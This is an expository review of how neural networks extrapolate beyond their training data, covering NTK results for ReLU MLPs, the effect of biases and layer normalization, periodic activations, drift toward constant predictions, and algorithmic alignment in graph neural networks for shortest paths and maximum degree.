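*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) calls an activation function "even-linear" if it is the sum of an even function and a linear one. In a network without biases, all the kernel features then split into an even part and a linear part. The target is odd, so g(−x) = −g(x), and the training set contains −x whenever it contains x. If f(x) fits such data, then −f(−x) fits them equally well with equally large weights. Only one solution has the smallest weights, so the two must be the same function, and f must be odd. The even parts therefore cancel out and leave a linear function, which is right everywhere because it is right at d independent points.

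With one input and no biases, the kernel is proportional to x × x′ when x and x′ have the same sign, and is zero otherwise. A single training example, with output 1 at x = 1, gives f(x) = max(0, x), which equals x for every positive input and 0 for every negative one. Adding a second example, with output −1 at x = −1, gives f(x) = x for all inputs.

Xu and colleagues checked the lemma numerically by computing the infinitely wide network's predictions for 100 randomly rotated training sets of this kind. The test error was zero up to rounding in every case. They note that reproducing this result requires a particular implementation of the kernel.

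### Theorem 2: the data must cover every direction

Real training data is unlikely to come in exactly mirrored pairs, so Theorem 2 instead requires the support of the training distribution to contain a connected set that meets every ray from the origin, such as a cube or a sphere around the origin. As the number of examples n grows, the network then converges to the linear target everywhere.

The proof divides the n training examples into batches of 2d. Each batch has some chance of being close to a set that satisfies Lemma 1. If a batch fails to be close with probability δ < 1, all of them fail with probability of about δ^(n/2d), which goes to zero as n grows. A training set close to an ideal one gives nearly the same kernel, and so nearly the same predictions. This argument gives little indication of how many examples are needed in practice. With 32 inputs, 64 random points are very unlikely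 to nearly form a mirrored set of perpendicular vectors, yet 10,000 examples were enough in the experiments.

For ReLU networks without biases, much of the result has a simpler explanation. Multiplying the input by a positive number c multiplies the output of every layer by c, so f(cx) = c f(x). If the network matches a linear target at one nonzero point on a ray from the origin, it matches the target along the whole ray. A network that matches the target at such a point on every ray therefore matches it everywhere. This holds at any depth and for any training method.

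The exact result does not hold with biases, which the proofs of Lemma 1 and Theorem 2 leave out. The constant 1 that represents the biases is the same for x and −x, so the two examples no longer mirror each other. This is why the kernel with biases in the example above predicted a slope of 0.595 instead of 1. It predicts 6.4 at x = 10. Filling the interval from −1 to 1 with training examples of y = x raises the eventual slope only to about 0.60. A wider range helps much more, because the constant 1 is then small compared with the inputs. The slope is about 0.92 for data from −5 to 5, and about 0.96 for data from −10 to 10.

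These figures assume that the biases start on the same scale as the other weights. They show that the network can learn a linear target perfectly inside a range that includes every direction and still continue with the wrong slope outside it. The two halves of the theory therefore describe slightly different networks. Theorem 1 is only interesting for networks with biases, because a network without them is exactly linear along the whole of every ray from the origin. A network without biases also could not fit x² between −1 and 1.

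### What happens when a direction is missing

Suppose an input is always positive in training. The functions x, |x| and max(0, x) then agree on every training example, but all differ on negative inputs. Ordinary linear regression avoids this problem because it considers only linear functions, and it needs only enough independent examples to determine the coefficients. An MLP can represent all three functions, so it needs data on both sides of zero. Xu and colleagues therefore describe their condition as a stricter version of the one for linear models.

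*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) describes the same weakness in terms of kernel features. Predictions are unreliable when a test input depends on features that the training data did not cover.

To test the condition, Xu and colleagues trained networks on linear functions of 1, 2 or 32 inputs. The training inputs extended to 5 or 10 from the origin, and the test inputs to 20 or 50. When the training data covered all directions, the networks extrapolated well. The researchers then restricted the training data in one of three ways, without changing the test distribution. They fixed the first input at 0.1, made some inputs always positive, or made some always negative. Errors became much larger, and the networks often failed to extrapolate.

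The argument about x² shows that at least the networks trained on nonlinear targets must have had biases. If the networks trained on linear targets had them too, their success goes somewhat beyond the theorem, though it fits the calculation above, where a range of 5 or 10 gives nearly the right slope.

Xu and colleagues connect missing directions with spurious correlations, in which features go together in the training data but not in general. If camels appear only in deserts in the training images, the data do not cover the direction that combines a camel with grass, and a network may extrapolate wrongly there even if the true rule is simple. This is more an analogy than an application of the theorem, because the theorem concerns linear functions of the inputs and recognizing a camel from pixels is not linear.

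The training data can cover fewer directions if the test inputs are restricted too. Distances and edge weights in a shortest-path problem are never negative, so training on them can never cover all directions. But the test inputs also lie on positive rays, and a network without biases only needs training data that covers those rays.

### Deeper and finite networks

All three results are about infinitely wide two-layer networks. The main evidence that ordinary networks also continue in straight lines is a large experiment by Xu and colleagues. They used more than 2,000 combinations of dataset and training settings, including networks with four layers. For each trained network, they chose 5,000 random directions, followed each one outwards from the edge of the training range, and recorded about 100 predictions over a distance of ten times the range. They fitted a straight line to the predictions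 along each direction and computed R², the share of the predictions' variation that the line accounts for.

More than 96% of the R² values were above 0.99. (The main text of the paper has "always", but the appendix gives the lower figure.) The predictions are therefore close to straight almost immediately, but R² can be high over such a stretch even when a function curves. Between 1 and 11, a straight-line fit would score 0.96 for x² and 0.98 for √x. A value of 0.99 therefore rules out a parabola but not a slight curve.

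*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) extends the 2020 theory somewhat, to infinitely wide ReLU networks of any depth. It proves that for each such architecture, there is a finite training set that makes the average prediction, over random initializations, grow without limit as the input moves away from the data. Unlike Theorem 1, it does not show that this growth settles into a straight line. In the paper's experiments, ordinary networks with two layers of 128 units learned a sine wave, a line and a parabola, and typically continued the local trend at the edge of the data.

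*Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar, 2026) studies very wide two-layer networks outside the NTK regime, where features change during training. Training adds random noise to each step and penalizes large weights. As the noise goes to zero, the learned function has at most 2𝒫 − 1 creases, even with infinitely many units, where 𝒫 is the number of ways a flat boundary can divide the training inputs into two groups.

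They also prove that no two of the remaining distinct units have the same pattern of activity on the training inputs. If a unit's crease lies entirely to one side of the data, the unit is active on either all the training inputs or none of them, so there can be at most two such creases. With one input variable, the function therefore has at most two kinks outside the training range. The result does not determine where those kinks are, so it only partly answers the question of where the last straight piece begins.

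Some trained networks' predictions drift towards a constant as inputs become less familiar, instead of continuing in a sloping line. Kang and colleagues observed this in convolutional networks and transformers in experiments on eight datasets. Rocha and colleagues, discussing these results, attribute the drift to high-dimensional inputs, bounded outputs and normalization layers, which rescale a network's internal values. They therefore limit their own claim of unbounded divergence to networks without normalization that predict an unbounded number.

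## How normalization layers and other activation functions change extrapolation

Each unit in a neural network applies a fixed curve, its activation function, to the weighted sum of its inputs. In their 2020 paper, Xu and colleagues also trained MLPs with three alternatives to ReLU: the square, the cosine, and tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. The targets were quadratic, cosine, tanh and linear functions. The networks extrapolated well when the activation resembled the target. For example, tanh networks extrapolated the tanh target but not the others.

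Even networks with a matching activation sometimes extrapolated poorly. On quadratic targets, with training inputs between −1 and 1 and test inputs between −5 and 5, two-layer networks of squaring units extrapolated well, but four-layer networks did not, because extra layers produce polynomials of higher degree. A two-layer network squares once, so it can only compute quadratic functions. With eight inputs, a quadratic function has 45 coefficients, which 20,000 training examples are more than enough to determine. A four-layer network squares three times in a row, which allows terms up to x⁸. A leftover term of 0.001x⁸ changes the output by at most 0.001 inside the training range, but by about 391 at x = 5, where a target of x² is only 25.

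The tanh networks needed a wide training range. They were trained on inputs from −100 to 100 and tested on inputs from −200 to 200. Tanh is already 0.995 at x = 3, so the training data included long stretches of both plateaus, and the network only had to continue them. Data from −1 to 1, where tanh reaches just 0.76, would give little information about the height at which it levels off. Cosine networks were hard to train, so Xu and colleagues used cosine targets with only one or two inputs and left out networks that fitted the training data badly. The good cosine results therefore apply only to runs in which training succeeded.

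### Periodic activations

Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, prove that along every ray from the origin, a tanh network approaches a constant and a ReLU network approaches a straight line, so neither can continue a periodic function indefinitely. The proofs go layer by layer and use only the activation's behaviour at very large positive and negative values, so they extend to smooth relatives of ReLU such as Swish, which can't continue a periodic function indefinitely either.

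Sine units can, but they are difficult to train. Shifting a unit's weighted sum by 2π leaves its output unchanged, which creates infinitely many local minima, settings that no small change improves. Ziyin and colleagues propose an activation they call Snake:

Snake(x) = x + (1/a) sin²(ax)

The number a sets the frequency. The slope is 1 + sin(2ax), which is never negative, so the curve ripples but never falls. Two units can cancel the linear part and leave a pure wave. For example, with a = 1, Snake(x) + Snake(−x) = 2 sin²x = 1 − cos 2x.

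The paper's "universal extrapolation theorem" states that a wide enough layer of Snake units can approximate any continuous, piecewise smooth periodic function to any accuracy over the whole number line. The theorem covers only what the network can represent, and training may produce a different function. The learned frequency also has to be almost exactly right, since sin(1.01x) stays close to sin x for a few cycles but is completely out of phase with it after 50.

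Ziyin and colleagues tried Snake on three real series:

- **Island weather.** On weekly temperatures from the Japanese island of Minamitorishima, Snake continued the yearly cycle with the right period. ReLU and tanh networks did not.
- **Body temperature.** The training data were 25 measurements of one person over ten days. The ReLU and tanh networks predicted more than 39 °C 20 days after the data ended. Snake stayed in the normal range and placed the daily low at about 4 a.m., although there were no measurements between midnight and 8 a.m. There was no test set, so the comparison relies on general knowledge of body temperature.
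- **US share prices.** The networks trained on the Wilshire 5000 index from 1995 to January 2020. Over the next four months, Snake's mean squared error was 0.0089, against 0.0113 for ReLU. It also predicted a recession that would end around early 2022. In fact, US share prices passed their earlier peak in August 2020 and rose through 2021.

The share price forecast illustrates the risk of a periodic activation, which can continue a cycle that the real series does not follow.

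### Why one normalization layer bounds the output

Layer normalization takes the values of all the units in a layer, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. The values 1, 2 and 3 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do 100, 200 and 300. Later layers therefore receive almost no information about the overall size of a very large input.

Ziomek and colleagues work out the consequences in the NTK regime. Averaged over random initializations, the trained network's prediction is

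f(x) = sum over i of αᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

where K is the kernel and the xᵢ are the training inputs. Training fixes the weights αᵢ, so the prediction far from the data depends on how K behaves there.

Without normalization, the kernel of a ReLU network grows roughly in proportion to the size of x. For example, if the two-layer kernel with biases from the previous section is fitted to a single training example, with output 1 at x = 1, the prediction's slope approaches 0.45 and the prediction at x = 1,000 is about 455. With several examples, the growing terms could cancel out. Ziomek and colleagues prove that growth without limit can occur at any depth. They choose training inputs that are all less than 90 degrees apart, with at least one nonzero output, and show that the cancellation is then incomplete in at least one direction.

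Adding one normalization layer anywhere in the network removes the growth:

1. The kernel is a sum with one term for each layer that has weights. Each term measures how similarly the outputs for two inputs respond to a change in that layer's weights.
2. Layers after the normalization receive values whose size no longer depends on the size of the input, so their terms stay bounded.
3. In layers before it, a change in the weights has an effect that grows with the input. But the normalization divides this effect by a standard deviation that grows at the same rate, so these terms level off too.
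4. There is therefore a constant C such that K(x, x) ≤ C for every x. Any kernel satisfies K(x, x′)² ≤ K(x, x) K(x′, x′), so K(x, xᵢ) cannot exceed C either.
5. The prediction is then at most C times the sum of the |αᵢ|, which is finite for any finite training set without repeated inputs.

If the normalization comes directly after the first layer's weighted sums, K(x, x) is the same for every x, so the prediction in the example with one training point can never exceed 1. The kernel depends only on the angle between the two inputs after the bias constant is appended to each. If that constant is 1, the angle is 39 degrees at x = 10 and never rises above 45 degrees as x grows, so the prediction hardly changes beyond x = 10.

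The bound can still be very large when two nearly identical training inputs have different outputs, because the network needs huge weights αᵢ to fit both.

A simpler argument bounds the output of a single finite network with fixed weights. The squares of n normalized values add up to at most n, so the later layers only receive inputs from a bounded region. However, this bound depends on the weights, and Ziomek and colleagues prove that no single bound holds for all weights that fit the training data. Their construction adds two units with very large constant values, one positive and one negative. These dominate the standard deviation, so the normalization divides every training input's values by nearly the same number, and the next layer can undo the division. With larger constants, this also works for inputs further from the training data. A useful bound therefore depends on gradient descent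 not finding such weights, which the kernel argument establishes only for infinitely wide networks.

### Experiments with layer normalization

Ziomek and colleagues added layer normalization to the small networks they trained on a sine wave, a line and a parabola. The predictions quickly levelled off outside the training range, and it made little difference whether the normalization came before the first hidden layer, the last or all of them.

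They also ran two tests on real data. In the first, networks trained only on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms predicted a measure of protein structure from nine physical and chemical features. The score was R², which this time measured how well the predictions accounted for the true values.

| Test proteins | With layer normalization | Without | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
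| Similar in size to the training set | 0.59 to 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Larger | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

The network without normalization made more extreme predictions for large proteins, and its errors grew fastest with surface area. XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, did slightly worse still, even though its predictions are bounded. Bounded output therefore doesn't by itself explain the gain from normalization.

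In the second test, the networks predicted people's ages from photographs of their faces. Ziomek and colleagues trained them on faces with four of the dataset's five ethnicity labels and tested them on the fifth, "Others". The best version, with normalization before the first hidden layer, had an R² of 0.47 on the new group and 0.68 on the familiar ones. The network without normalization matched it on the familiar groups but did clearly worse on the new one.

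A bounded output suits a target with a natural limit, such as human age, but not one that keeps growing. If the true function is y = x and the network's output can never exceed 20, the error is at least 80 at x = 100 and at least 980 at x = 1,000. In the experiment with the line, only the network without normalization continued correctly. A bounded output would also be a problem for a Bellman–Ford module, which has to add distances of any size. Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that stable extrapolation need not be correct, and that for some datasets a continuing linear trend is preferable.

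*The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) shows mathematically that a normalization layer reduces the network's Lipschitz constant when the values entering the layer vary widely. The Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which the network can magnify a difference between two inputs. With several such layers, the reductions multiply. This is a weaker property than a bounded output, because a function with a small Lipschitz constant can still grow without limit, though slowly.

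### Drift toward a constant

In the drift that Kang, Setlur and colleagues describe in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), predictions often approach the best constant prediction, which minimizes the average training loss if the network must ignore its input. This is the average training label for squared error, and the frequency of each class in the training data for a classifier.

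The experiments used high-dimensional inputs, mostly images, and three loss functions. The test inputs included noisy or blurred images, sketches in place of photographs, and product reviews by new users. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, Kang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The classifier's score was 0.5 if it could not tell the two apart and 1 if it separated them perfectly. As the score rose, the neural networks' predictions generally came closer to the constant.

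The evidence from text is weaker than that from images. Kang and colleagues used only one text dataset, which was also their only test of a transformer, and they kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network misclassified. Networks tend to be less certain about examples they misclassify, so this choice may itself have moved the average prediction toward the constant.

The proposed mechanism has two parts. First, each layer's weights respond mainly to the few directions in which its training features vary. An unfamiliar input produces features that lie partly outside these directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. Second, once the signal is small, the biases determine most of the output, and in a trained network the biases alone give roughly the best constant prediction. Measurements on networks trained on handwritten digits, small photographs and ImageNet, a large image collection,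 supported the mechanism. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* reports a related pattern in a network trained on the digits 0 to 4. Those digits formed separate clusters in the features of the network's kernel, while the unseen digits 5 to 9 remained mixed together.

Normalization does not appear to be necessary for the drift. Kang and colleagues compared otherwise identical networks with layer normalization, batch normalization (which rescales values using statistics from a group of examples) or no normalization, and found similar trends in all three. This counts against part of Rocha and colleagues' explanation, which lists normalization among the causes.

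The pattern has exceptions. Images altered to fool a digit classifier produced larger features than normal and moved predictions away from the constant. In a network that predicted age from faces, blurring the images caused the expected drift, but adding speckled noise raised the predicted ages. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

A designer can use the drift by choosing a loss whose best constant output is a cautious answer. In one experiment, networks could either name one of ten image classes or abstain. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4 and abstaining scored 0. Naming a class without looking at the image earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average, so the best constant output is to abstain. Networks trained to predict these rewards abstained more often as images became less familiar. Ordinary classifiers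 almost never abstained, because their best constant output matches the class frequencies and gives abstention no weight.

### How drift and linear growth can coexist

The same network's predictions can drift toward a constant and also grow linearly, because the two findings involve different kinds of unfamiliar input. Theorem 1 concerns inputs that keep growing in size. Kang and colleagues mostly changed the content of the inputs while keeping their size within a limited range, and their theory assumes that no input is longer than 1. The prediction may have a small slope in an unfamiliar direction. If the slope is 0.01, the prediction changes by only 0.01 over a distance of 1, but by 10 over a distance of 1,000.

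Ziomek and colleagues offer a related explanation, that the kernel of a ReLU network is nearly constant for inputs of moderate size when the inputs have very many dimensions. Their condition for unlimited growth is that all training inputs are less than 90 degrees apart. This is also unlikely to happen by chance, because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Raw images can easily meet the condition because pixel values are never negative, but subtracting the average image before training changes this.

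Outside the training data, the architecture and training method determine how a network's predictions continue. The straight-line rule for ReLU networks is a special case of this. After training on y = x between −1 and 1, the output of a tanh network or one with layer normalization eventually levels off, while the output of a plain ReLU network can keep rising.

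## The linear alignment hypothesis for graph neural networks

A plain ReLU MLP that learns a linear function keeps roughly the right slope outside its training range if the data cover enough directions. Xu and colleagues combine this result with algorithmic alignment to argue that a GNN can extrapolate if its architecture carries out an algorithm's nonlinear steps and leaves only linear steps for the modules to learn.

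### One node with two neighbours

In the four-node graph from the Bellman–Ford example, the direct route to node a has length 4 and the route through b has length 3. Suppose all route lengths in the training data lie between 0 and 5, and the test graph is the same graph with every edge weight multiplied by ten. The two routes then have lengths 40 and 30, so the correct distance is 30.

With min-aggregation, the module only has to learn to add distance and edge weight. If it learns this exactly, the network outputs 3 on the first graph and 30 on the second. Small errors have a limited effect. For example, if the module's outputs are all 4% too low, it gives 28.8 on the second graph, but the aggregation still selects the route through b because both candidate distances shrink in the same proportion.

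With sum-aggregation, the modules have to compute the minimum. They can do this with the smooth approximation from the previous version of the theory. The first module turns each cost c into e^(−2c), the aggregation adds the results, and a later module takes the logarithm of the sum and multiplies it by −½. Suppose both modules fit their curves perfectly inside the training range and follow the tangent outside it.

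| Costs of the two routes | Correct distance | Min-aggregation | Sum-aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 (training range) | 3 | 3 | 2.94 |
| 40 and 30 | 30 | 30 | 34.65 |
| 100 and 30 | 30 | 30 | 64.65 |

Outside the training range, the sum-based network computes an average instead of a minimum. The two tangents combine to exactly (c₁ + c₂)/2 − ½ log 2, so a very long second route makes the answer wrong even though no traveller would take it. Other curves would give different numbers, but once both modules are linear in the cost, the output still depends only on the sum of the costs. The network therefore gives the same output for costs of 30 and 40 as for costs of 20 and 50, although the minimums are 30 and 20.

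The survey *Combinatorial optimization and reasoning with graph neural networks* (2021) uses the same argument to explain why max-aggregation works well for shortest paths. A maximum can replace a minimum because min(a, b) = −max(−a, −b). The modules then only have to change signs and add, which are both linear operations.

The argument so far concerns what training is likely to find, but Rosenbluth, Toenshoff and Grohe prove in *Some Might Say All You Need Is Sum* (2023) that for some tasks no suitable weights exist. Sum-based GNNs can approximate every max-based GNN when the input features are bounded, but not when they are unbounded. In the bounded case, the required network size grows as the allowed error shrinks.

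Their counterexample is a star, a central node joined to k outer nodes that all have the same feature c. The central node must output c, which is the minimum, the maximum and the mean of its neighbours' features. Summing the features gives k × c, and the network can also count the neighbours to get k. But recovering c requires dividing k × c by k, and a piecewise linear network cannot divide accurately over an unlimited range. For any weights of the sum-based network and any error limit, some choice of k and c makes the error exceed that limit.

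### Hypothesis 1

Xu and colleagues state the general idea as Hypothesis 1, which they call linear algorithmic alignment:

Let f: X → ℝ be the function to learn, and let N be a neural network with m MLP modules. Suppose there are m linear functions g₁, …, gₘ such that replacing the modules with these functions makes N compute f. Then for any ε > 0, there is a set of training examples (xᵢ, f(xᵢ)), drawn from a proper subset D of X, such that training N on them by gradient descent with squared loss produces a function f̂ with ‖f̂ − f‖ < ε.

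The 2019 definition also allowed curved functions that can be learned from few examples, such as (x − y)², but the stricter one does not. If a module learns this function from differences of up to 3 and then continues along the tangent beyond that range, it outputs 171 for a difference of 30, where the correct value is 900.

The hypothesis is only that some suitable training set exists. It doesn't include a method for finding one or specify how many examples are needed. A network trained on another set from the same region may fail to extrapolate, as MLPs often did on linear targets when the training data missed some directions.

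Taken literally, the hypothesis also specifies little about distance from the training data. D only has to be smaller than X, so it could leave out just one point of X. Researchers usually take a stronger, informal claim from it, that linear alignment helps a network extrapolate from a limited range to a much wider one. In an earlier wording, Xu and colleagues tied this claim to dynamic programming tasks.

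The hypothesis also allows for networks that extrapolate without linear alignment. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) study recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, on the task of reporting whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Such networks can learn to do this on sequences far longer than any in training. They repeat a nonlinear step, in which a one switches the state between "odd" and "even" and a zero leaves it unchanged. Training can cover all four combinations of state and input, so a longer sequence requires more steps but no new kind of step. Linearity matters when the modules receive inputs outside their training range, as they do when distances grow.

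### Building the nonlinearity into the architecture or the inputs

A designer can supply the nonlinear steps in two places. The first is the architecture, as with the choice of min-aggregation. Another example is multiplication, which becomes addition after a logarithm:

x × y = exp( log x + log y )

If the network has fixed logarithm and exponential operations, a module between them only has to learn to add in order to multiply. A network that has learned this from small numbers can multiply 200 by 300, because log 200 + log 300 is about 11.0 and exp(11.0) is about 60,000. Xu and colleagues cite neural arithmetic work by Trask and colleagues (2018) and Madsen and Johansen (2020) as examples of this approach.

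The method works directly only for positive numbers, and the exponential magnifies errors. If the module's sum is 1% too high, the computed product is about 3% too high for 5 × 6 and about 12% too high for 200 × 300.

Fixed operations could also make sum-aggregation work in the shortest-path example. With a built-in exponential before the sum and a logarithm after it, the network would output almost exactly 30 for path lengths of 40 and 30. Sum-aggregation failed earlier only because MLPs had to learn these two functions from a limited range.

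The second place to encode the nonlinearity is the input. Jegelka gives the example of predicting how objects move under gravity from their masses, positions and velocities. The pull between two objects falls with the square of the distance, so a module that receives raw positions has to learn a steep curve. If two planets come ten times closer than any pair in training, the pull is 100 times stronger than at the shortest training distance, and extending the learned curve in a straight line greatly underestimates it.

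The designer can instead calculate the curved part in advance and attach it to the edge from object v to object u:

w(v,u) = m(v) × (x(v) − x(u)) / ‖x(v) − x(u)‖³

where m is mass and x is position. Over a short time step, the change in u's velocity is a constant times the sum of these edge features. The module has to learn only that constant, and sum-aggregation, which was wrong for shortest paths, is now the right choice.

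Xu and colleagues also suggest that networks could learn such representations, for example by pretraining on data from outside the range of the labelled examples, as the language model BERT does with text. This relaxes the problem somewhat, because the network has already seen unlabelled inputs from the wider range, although it must still extrapolate from the labelled examples.

### Maximum degree

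Xu and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for one simple task, finding the highest degree in a graph, where a node's degree is its number of neighbours. A network can do this in one round. Each node counts its neighbours, and the readout takes the largest count.

GNNs with sum-aggregation and sum-readout do not extrapolate well on this task (Corollary 1). In the simplest case, with one round and identical node features, every neighbour sends the same message, so the last MLP receives only a double sum proportional to the number of edges. A four-node path and a four-node star both have three edges, but their maximum degrees are 2 and 3, so the network must get at least one of them wrong, even in training.

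Limiting the data to complete graphs, in which every pair of nodes has an edge, removes this ambiguity but doesn't solve the problem of extrapolation. A complete graph of 10 nodes has 45 edges and a maximum degree of 9, while one of 100 nodes has 4,950 edges and a maximum degree of 99. The degree grows roughly like the square root of the number of edges, and a ReLU MLP cannot continue that curve beyond its training range. If it followed the curve's tangent at 45 edges, it would predict a degree of about 525 for the larger graph.

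Replacing the sum in the readout with a maximum leaves only linear steps to learn. For this architecture, Xu and colleagues prove Theorem 3. It assumes that all nodes have the same feature, and it describes each training graph by four numbers:

( deg_max, deg_min, N_max × deg_max, N_min × deg_min )

Here deg_max and deg_min are the highest and lowest degrees in the graph, and N_max and N_min are the numbers of nodes that have them. For example, a star with three outer nodes gives (3, 1, 3, 3). If the vectors of the training graphs span ℝ⁴, meaning four of them are linearly independent, a one-layer GNN with max-readout, trained with squared loss in the NTK regime, learns the maximum degree.

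This does not follow directly from the theorem about MLPs and linear functions, because that theorem assumes every example is labelled with the MLP's correct output, whereas a module inside a GNN gets feedback only through the network's final answer. The proof therefore analyses the kernel of a whole GNN, simplified to have linear modules.

The minimum degree matters because weights can be negative. A hidden unit with weight a multiplies each node's degree by a, and the readout takes the largest product. That product is a × deg_max if a is positive and a × deg_min if a is negative, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the order. The numbers of tied nodes matter because every node with the largest product contributes to the gradient of the first layer's weights. The trained network's prediction is then a weighted sum of the maximum degree, the minimum degree and the two counts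 of tied nodes. Training has to find the weights 1, 0, 0 and 0, which are the only solution when the training graphs supply four linearly independent vectors of these numbers.

### Why paths, cycles and regular graphs are not enough

Some families of graphs do not meet the condition, however many examples they supply. Xu and colleagues list paths, cycles, ladders and C-regular graphs, in which every node has degree C. For a graph with n nodes, the four numbers are:

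| Family | The four numbers | A wrong rule that fits every example |
|---|---|---|
| Paths | 2, 1, 2(n − 2), 2 | Twice the minimum degree |
| Cycles | 2, 2, 2n, 2n | The minimum degree |
| C-regular graphs | C, C, Cn, Cn | The minimum degree |
| Ladders | 3, 2, 3(n − 4), 8 | One and a half times the minimum degree |

Within each family only n changes, so the vectors span two dimensions instead of four. Training only on cycles does not determine whether the task is to find the highest degree or the lowest. The two are symmetric in the kernel, so the solution with the smallest weights is their average. On a star with five outer nodes, where the degrees are 5 and 1, this network would predict 3.

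The theorem's condition is more permissive than Xu and colleagues' description of it. They say it is violated when all training graphs have the same maximum or minimum degree. But paths of four and five nodes and cycles of three and four nodes give the vectors (2, 1, 4, 2), (2, 1, 6, 2), (2, 2, 6, 6) and (2, 2, 8, 8), which span ℝ⁴. According to Theorem 3, a network trained on these four graphs would learn the maximum degree of every graph, although the correct answer in training is always 2.

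That result depends on the simplified network, which has no bias term. If its output had one, the rule "always answer 2" would fit the same data, and nothing in training would favor the correct rule. Using training graphs with different maximum degrees is therefore a sensible precaution in practice, even where the theorem does not require it.

The condition is still mild compared with what a GNN with unrestricted modules needs. Jegelka reports a theorem by Yehudai and colleagues that applies when every test graph contains a node whose surroundings have a pattern absent from training. For any whole-graph prediction task that a GNN can solve, another GNN with at most three more rounds is perfect on the training distribution and arbitrarily wrong on every test graph. A star with 100 outer nodes has such a pattern if the training graphs are small, but Theorem 3 still covers it because the restricted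 architecture and the bias of gradient descent together exclude the bad solutions.

The best aggregation operation depends on the step of the algorithm. The nodes in this network must first count their neighbours, which calls for a sum rather than a maximum. Rosenbluth and colleagues prove that no GNN using only mean- or max-aggregation can approximate that count on graphs of every size. In *How Aggregation Functions Affect the Uniform Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, Hauke and Wałęga (2026) find that GNNs with sum-aggregation can express strictly more than those with max-aggregation when node labels consist of zeros and ones and the output is yes or no.

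Theorem 3 concerns finding the maximum degree, which takes one round, so it gives no guarantee for algorithms that repeat a step many times. Nerem and colleagues later proved such a guarantee for shortest paths using a different method.

### Does the designer have to know the algorithm already?

The main objection to the hypothesis is that the designer must supply the difficult part of the solution. Choosing min-aggregation for shortest paths is easy for someone who knows Bellman–Ford. The edge feature for gravity contains nearly all of Newton's law, so the network only has to learn a constant. When the algorithm for a task is unknown, the hypothesis does not identify the nonlinear steps. Xu and colleagues accept that finding them takes domain knowledge or a search over models.

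Researchers also risk explaining results only after seeing them. If a network extrapolates, they can look for an algorithm that makes its modules linear, and if it fails, they can say that the alignment was poor. Dudzik and Veličković point out that training a generic GNN was not enough for many algorithmic tasks. Separate papers proposed special designs for sequential algorithms, data structures, physics simulations and tasks that need extra memory.

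The objection is weaker where the theory makes predictions before training. For the task of finding the maximum degree, the theory predicts that changing the readout from a sum to a maximum will help, but that the improved network will still fail if it is trained only on cycles. Knowing the algorithm is not enough to make the second prediction, since a person who knows how to find a maximum degree might see nothing wrong with training on cycles. Xu and colleagues tested predictions about both the network's operations and its training data.

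Another reply is that dynamic programming covers many tasks with a small set of nonlinear operations. A designer who suspects that a task has this form can try all 16 combinations of sum, mean, maximum and minimum in the aggregation and the readout without knowing the full algorithm. Dudzik and Veličković's common form supports this to some extent, because it treats Bellman–Ford as one of a family of algorithms that differ only in their two basic operations.

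However, members of that family differ in how much they leave for the module to learn:

- For the shortest path, the module adds a distance and an edge weight, which is linear.
- For the most reliable path, where each edge has a probability of working, the module multiplies two probabilities. This becomes linear if the inputs are logarithms.
- For the widest path, where the narrowest edge limits the whole route, the module has to take the minimum of the width so far and the next edge's width. Max-aggregation over the neighbours leaves that second nonlinearity in the module.

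A designer searching over designs also needs a way to recognize the right one. Accuracy inside the training range may not be enough, since a sum-based network can approximate the minimum there almost as well as a min-based network. The designer needs at least a few labelled examples from outside that range, such as larger graphs that an exact algorithm has solved.

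## Proofs that low training loss forces a network to compute shortest paths

Nerem and colleagues prove a guarantee for shortest paths that, unlike Theorem 3, covers repeated steps and finite networks of any width. They choose a small set of training graphs and show that any network with a low enough loss on that set must compute shortest paths. This holds regardless of how training produced the weights, so the proof does not follow gradient descent.

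In the version that Nerem and colleagues published in 2026, the claim is that a trained GNN implements K steps of Bellman–Ford if it minimizes a loss that includes a penalty for nonzero parameters. If its loss is within ε of the minimum, it computes K-step distances (the lengths of the shortest paths with at most K edges) on graphs of any size, up to an error of O(ε).

### Five parameters and eight graphs

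The argument is easiest to follow for a network with one round and five parameters, p, q, r, b and c:

h₁(u) = σ( r × min over v in N(u) of σ( p h₀(v) + q w(v,u) + b ) + c )

Here σ is the ReLU function, and each node again counts as its own neighbour. The network computes one step of Bellman–Ford if r is positive, b is not negative, rp = rq = 1 and rb + c = 0. For example, p, q and r can all be 1, or p and q can be 2 and r can be ½.

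The training set consists of eight paths. Four have a single edge each, with weights 2, 4, 6 and 8. The source starts at 0 and the far node at β, the large number that stands for infinity, so the correct output at the far node is the edge weight. The other four paths have two edges and start from the state after the first step of the algorithm. Their nodes hold 0, a and β, and the last edge has weight 0, so the correct output at the last node is a. The single-edge paths isolate q because the source's value is 0, and the two-edge paths isolate p because the last edge's weight is 0.

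In a single-edge path, the output at the far node can arise in three ways:

1. The minimum selects the far node's own message. That message depends on β but not on the edge weight, so the output is a constant, which can be right for at most one of the four paths.
2. The minimum selects the source's message, but the inner ReLU has cut it off at zero. The output is again a constant and can be right for at most one path.
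3. The minimum selects the source's message without a cut-off. The output is then rq × a + rb + c, a straight line in the edge weight a.

The outputs for at least two of the paths must therefore lie on the straight line. A line that gives the correct output at two different weights has slope 1 and intercept 0, so rq = 1 and rb + c = 0. The same argument for the two-edge paths gives rp = 1.

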